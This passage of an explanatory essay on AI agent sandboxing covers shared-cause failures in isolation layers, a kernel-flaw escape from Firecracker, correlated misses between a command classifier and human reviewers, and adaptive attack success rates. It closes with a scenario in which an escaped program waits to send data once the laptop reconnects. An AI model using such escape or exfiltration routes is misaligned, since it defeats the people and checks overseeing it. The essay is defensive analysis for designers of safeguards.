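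Guardrails often fail from a shared cause. Anthropic's Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms around its virtual machine, but the kernel inside the machine enforces four of them. An attacker who takes over that kernel defeats all four at once, so Anthropic relies mostly on the other two. In 2026, one class of Linux kernel flaws affected several of Amazon's container services, according to AWS (2026), because they all run on Linux.

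Firecracker has a second layer called the jailer, which restricts the monitor in case an attacker takes it over. Yibelo's demonstration ran without the jailer, though iTnews points out that production systems normally use it. But the jailer relies on the host's kernel to enforce its restrictions, and the flaw Yibelo demonstrated was in that kernel. Amazon has also disclosed flaws in both layers this year, one in the jailer in January, in AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), and one in the monitor in April. An attacker with only one of those two flaws would still have faced the other layer.

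It is hard to establish whether two layers fail independently because researchers seldom test both on the same attempts. Anthropic did so when it compared its classifier with human testers on 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the roughly 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had been independent. People and the classifier apparently tended to overlook the same commands, so together they gave less protection than their separate results suggest.

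To be 95 per cent confident that two layers fail together no more than once in 10,000 attempts, researchers need about 30,000 independent attempts without a joint failure. The tests of GAAP, LACUNA and Randori used between 140 and about 1,900 attempts each, and many of those had no chance of working.

Even a very large test may not represent a real attacker, who chooses attempts instead of drawing them at random. Anthropic reports that, in one benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A failure rate per attempt can also be misleading for ordinary software, because a flawed network filter may block an attacker completely until someone discovers the flaw, and then let nearly every attempt through.

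The trip budget can have layers of protection that share fewer causes of failure. The host could give the program no function for reaching the network, run it in a virtual machine with no network card, and let the user disconnect her laptop from the internet while it runs. The first two layers depend on the host's software, but the third doesn't. If she deletes the virtual machine before reconnecting, a program that escaped only the software limits on the network can't send anything. But if it has taken over the laptop, it can wait and send data once she is back online.
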